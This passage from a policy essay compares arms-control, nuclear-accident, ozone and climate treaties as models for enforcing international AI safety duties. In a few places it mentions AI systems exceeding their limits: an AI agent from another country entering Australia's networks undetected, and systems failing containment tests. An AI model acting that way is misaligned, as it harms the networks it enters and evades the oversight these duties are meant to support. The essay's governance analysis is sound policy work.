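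Syria therefore lost most of a large chemical arsenal and went on using what it kept. The agreement achieved this much because Syria faced a credible threat of air strikes and its protector, Russia, wanted a deal. The threat is an awkward model for AI, since the strikes would have had no clear basis in the UN Charter. The bargain between the United States and Russia would transfer to AI, although in 2013 neither had to give up any weapons of its own.

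### Warning other countries about a nuclear accident

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

Governments agreed on a convention on early notification within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and it entered into force that October. A country that has an accident likely to spread radiation across a border must immediately tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The Soviet Union, where the Chernobyl accident happened, also signed. Governments agreed easily partly because giving notice takes little effort,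 every country with reactors might need a warning from another, and fallout would reveal an accident even if a country tried to hide it.

The convention has no penalties, and it places the duty on the state where the accident happens, so Sweden would not have violated it by keeping its measurements to itself. No country sued the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, though several reserved the right to do so.

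Compliance has varied since then. Japan informed the agency about the Fukushima accident on the day it happened in 2011. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material from nuclear fuel. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country has ever given notice of one. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so other governments did not press the matter very hard.

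An AI convention on this model would be useful, but it would lack the independent check that the Swedish alarms provided. A victim may not notice when an AI agent from another country enters its network, and Australia did not notice when this happened to it. A developer that kept quiet could therefore expect to avoid detection more often than a reactor operator could.

### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It is the clearest example of a duty that outside states carried out routinely. From 1990, members had to ban imports of these chemicals from countries that had not joined, and they later had to ban exports to those countries too. Customs officers could enforce these rules without judging whether anyone had behaved badly.

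The Montreal Protocol's trade rules soon made it expensive to stay out. South Korea, whose manufacturers depended on exports, joined in 1992, and scholars often cite these rules as a reason. Members also set up a fund in 1990 to cover poorer countries' cost of switching to other chemicals, and China and India joined within two years. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, so the American producer DuPont had less reason to fight the ban. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* says the protocol eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide and calls it a notable exception among environmental treaties.

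The system also exposed a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. A second team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and emissions fell back sharply by 2019 without any member imposing sanctions. It helped that anyone with the right instruments could check the air and that China gained little from protecting a few illegal foam suppliers.

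The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change has no equivalent trade rule. Each country chooses its own target, and the compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Only about a dozen of 195 countries submitted new targets by the deadline of 10 February 2025. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, and nobody could penalise it for leaving.

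The Paris Agreement may still have helped limit warming. When governments adopted it, the UN Environment Programme expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C this century. By 2025 it expected about 2.8°C under existing policies. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain a large part of the drop, and it is hard to say how much investment in them the agreement encouraged.

Trade penalties used to enforce rules also hurt the members. In 2026, the European Union began charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and some other goods, and India and China objected strongly. The CFC industry was small by comparison. AI is closer to fossil fuels in this respect, because large parts of the economy increasingly depend on it.

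### The cases side by side

| Case | What outside states had to do | Could they see the breach? | Main response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | Prevent genocide, though the duty's reach abroad was unclear | Yes, with warnings months before | Cut the UN force, then enlarged it too late | About 800,000 dead |
| Srebrenica, 1995 | Prevent genocide | Serbia knew of a serious risk | Lawsuit | Declaration in 2007, no compensation |
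| Libya, 2011 | Nothing binding; a promise to consider action | Yes | Air strikes | Advance stopped, government overthrown, later civil war |
| Syrian civil war, 2011–2024 | The same promise | Yes | Western sanctions, foreign trials | Vetoes, over 306,000 civilian deaths in ten years |
| Myanmar, 2017 | Prevent genocide | Yes, mainly afterwards | Lawsuit by The Gambia | Judgment in 2026, abuses continue |
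| North Korea | Enforce UN sanctions from 2006 | Yes | Trade bans | Severe costs, but about 50 warheads |
| Soviet biological weapons | Nothing beyond not helping; a right to complain | Hardly, until a defector spoke | Private pressure | Admission in 1992 |
| Syrian chemical weapons | Apply any sanctions the UN ordered | Partly | Threat of force, then inspections | 1,300 tonnes destroyed, later attacks |
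| Reactor accidents | Notify others of one's own accidents | Usually, from fallout | Monitoring and public questions | Mostly prompt notice, some silence |
| Ozone layer | Restrict trade with non-members | Yes, from air samples | Trade bans, funding | 98% phase-out |
| Paris Agreement | Set and report one's own targets | Yes | Publicity | Some progress, no penalty for leaving |

Everyone could see the killing in Rwanda and Syria, but that was not enough to stop it. Secrecy also did serious damage, because it let the Soviet Union run a huge illegal biological weapons programme for almost two decades while other countries could only suspect it.

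Trade penalties worked best when treaty members announced them in advance and applied them automatically, as under the Montreal Protocol. North Korea faced much harsher penalties, but only after it had nuclear weapons, which it valued more than trade. Affordable substitutes also helped companies give up CFCs, whereas North Korea's leaders saw nothing that could replace a nuclear deterrent.

Permanent members of the Security Council protected wrongdoers by blocking action over Syria and ending the expert panel on North Korea. Enforcement could also fail without such protection, as it did in Rwanda. But the Council did not enforce the rule in any case where a permanent member firmly protected the wrongdoer.

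The regimes also differ in what members gain from each other's compliance. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade rules rest on an exchange of benefits, so a country harmed by a breach has its own reason to bring a case. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, so they rely mainly on reports and complaints. In disarmament, a single state acting alone can harm everyone, so members want independent inspections.

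### Which of these features AI has

Dangerous AI development is hard to detect. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether a system inside it has failed a containment test. In this respect, AI development is much more like work in a biological laboratory than a nuclear test. But frontier training needs many chips and a lot of electricity, whereas a small laboratory can grow anthrax. Inspectors would therefore at least know which sites to visit if the host state admitted them.

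Nobody yet sells a cheap substitute that would give a developer the same capabilities with much less danger. Users have more options. Many hospitals and offices could keep using existing models if a laboratory postponed the next one, so a delay would harm them less than a sudden loss of service. The developer and its government would bear most of the burden, and they expect large gains from being first.

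Of the Montreal Protocol's features, trade penalties would be the easiest for outside states to supply. A few firms in a few countries make the essential chips and machines, and chip production is even more concentrated than CFC production was. A similar rule would require supplier states to refuse exports to any country outside an agreed safety system. They could apply it without proving that a particular laboratory was careless. However, the two largest host states might retaliate, whereas in 1987 the United States, the largest economy, was one of the protocol's main supporters.

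The last feature would be the greatest obstacle to enforcement in the case of AI. In the cases above, a great power protected someone else's conduct because of alliances or trade. With AI, the United States and China would be protecting their own companies, which each regards as vital to its security. The closest parallel is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Security Council, and other states never brought the programme before it.

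In the four-state example, the machinery state has a tool that resembles the Montreal trade rule, and the failed tests give it unusually good evidence. But the host state could block any UN response, much as Russia blocked action on Syria, and would have more at stake than Russia had.

### Are such duties empty?

The best statistical evidence supports sceptics of treaties. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a review of 224 studies of treaties' effects. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced the results governments had intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, possibly because repressive governments earned praise for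 signing it and faced no penalty for breaking it.

Poirier and Hoffman also compared ways of holding treaty members to their promises. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, seemed likely to make treaties work better. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules were not linked to better results. This raises doubts about starting outside states with modest duties, such as sharing information and joining talks, which sceptics can accept largely because they carry no penalties.

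The finding has limits, since an average can hide a success as large as the Montreal Protocol and there are few rigorous studies of many treaties. Transparency rules also usually require a state to report on its own performance, often years later. By contrast, a warning about a specific danger lets the recipient act at once, such as by disconnecting a server, even if nobody ever punishes the sender for being late.

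Defenders of weak duties would point to other effects. Sanctions did not disarm North Korea, but they made its nuclear weapons far more expensive and may have discouraged other states from seeking their own. The Genocide Convention had gone almost unused for 45 years when Bosnia sued, and The Gambia has since used it to win a judgment against Myanmar's military government. The failure to stop the Rwandan genocide also changed later behaviour. Many of the officials who argued for acting in Libya in 2011 had Rwanda in mind, and the UN Security Council acted within a month.

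Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties had larger measured effects when researchers counted from signing than when they counted from ratification or entry into force, which also supports this reading. They suggest that governments may influence one another during negotiations, before the treaty binds anyone. Smaller negotiating groups also appeared to produce stronger results, which favours an agreement among the main chip suppliers over a treaty open to every country from the start.

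Most of these benefits arrive late. Bosnia waited almost 14 years for its judgment and the Rohingya about nine, and the responsibility to protect came more than a decade after the Rwandan genocide. After the worst AI accidents, there might be no later disaster to handle better, so a duty that mainly shapes the response to the next one is worth much less for AI than for atrocities or pollution, unless smaller incidents such as the Medicare breach come first.

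The earlier cases also suggest why some duties worked. Customs officers could refuse a shipment of CFCs because the rule specified exactly what to do and placed little burden on their government, and nuclear authorities can send a notice for the same reason. The duty to prevent genocide did not specify what the Security Council had to do on 21 April 1994, and every effective option carried a heavy burden. A duty on AI that named the act, the official responsible and the event that triggers it would be closer to the CFC and nuclear duties, even without strong penalties.

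### The cases nobody sees

All these comparisons are biased toward failures, because a disaster that outsiders prevent leaves far less evidence than one like the Rwandan genocide. Kenya may be a case where outsiders prevented something worse. Violence after its election in December 2007 killed more than 1,000 people before African mediators led by Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General, negotiated a power-sharing deal. Supporters of the responsibility to protect cite this as a successful use of the principle. But the mediators might have gone without it, and nobody can know how much worse the violence would have become without them.

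The political scientist Nicholas Miller found a similar problem in judging sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) he argued that the threat of American sanctions works best on countries that depend on the United States, and that these countries usually give up early or never start. The countries that are actually sanctioned had already decided to endure it. Anyone who looks only at North Korea will therefore underestimate how well the threat of sanctions works. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Alliances and the expense of building a bomb also helped keep the number down.

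A second bias, in the opposite direction, makes treaties look more effective than they are. George Downs and two colleagues argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. Prompt notice of reactor accidents might be an example, since a government can rarely hide the fallout for long. Good compliance with an AI notification rule would prove little about the rule's effect if companies reported only the incidents that victims were about to discover.

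Governments could reduce both problems for AI by keeping records from the beginning. An outside state that sent a warning about a training run could log what it knew, what it asked for and whether the developer changed its plans. The logs could stay secret for some years to protect sources. Without these records, a run that a developer quietly postponed after a foreign warning would look the same as a run that was never dangerous.
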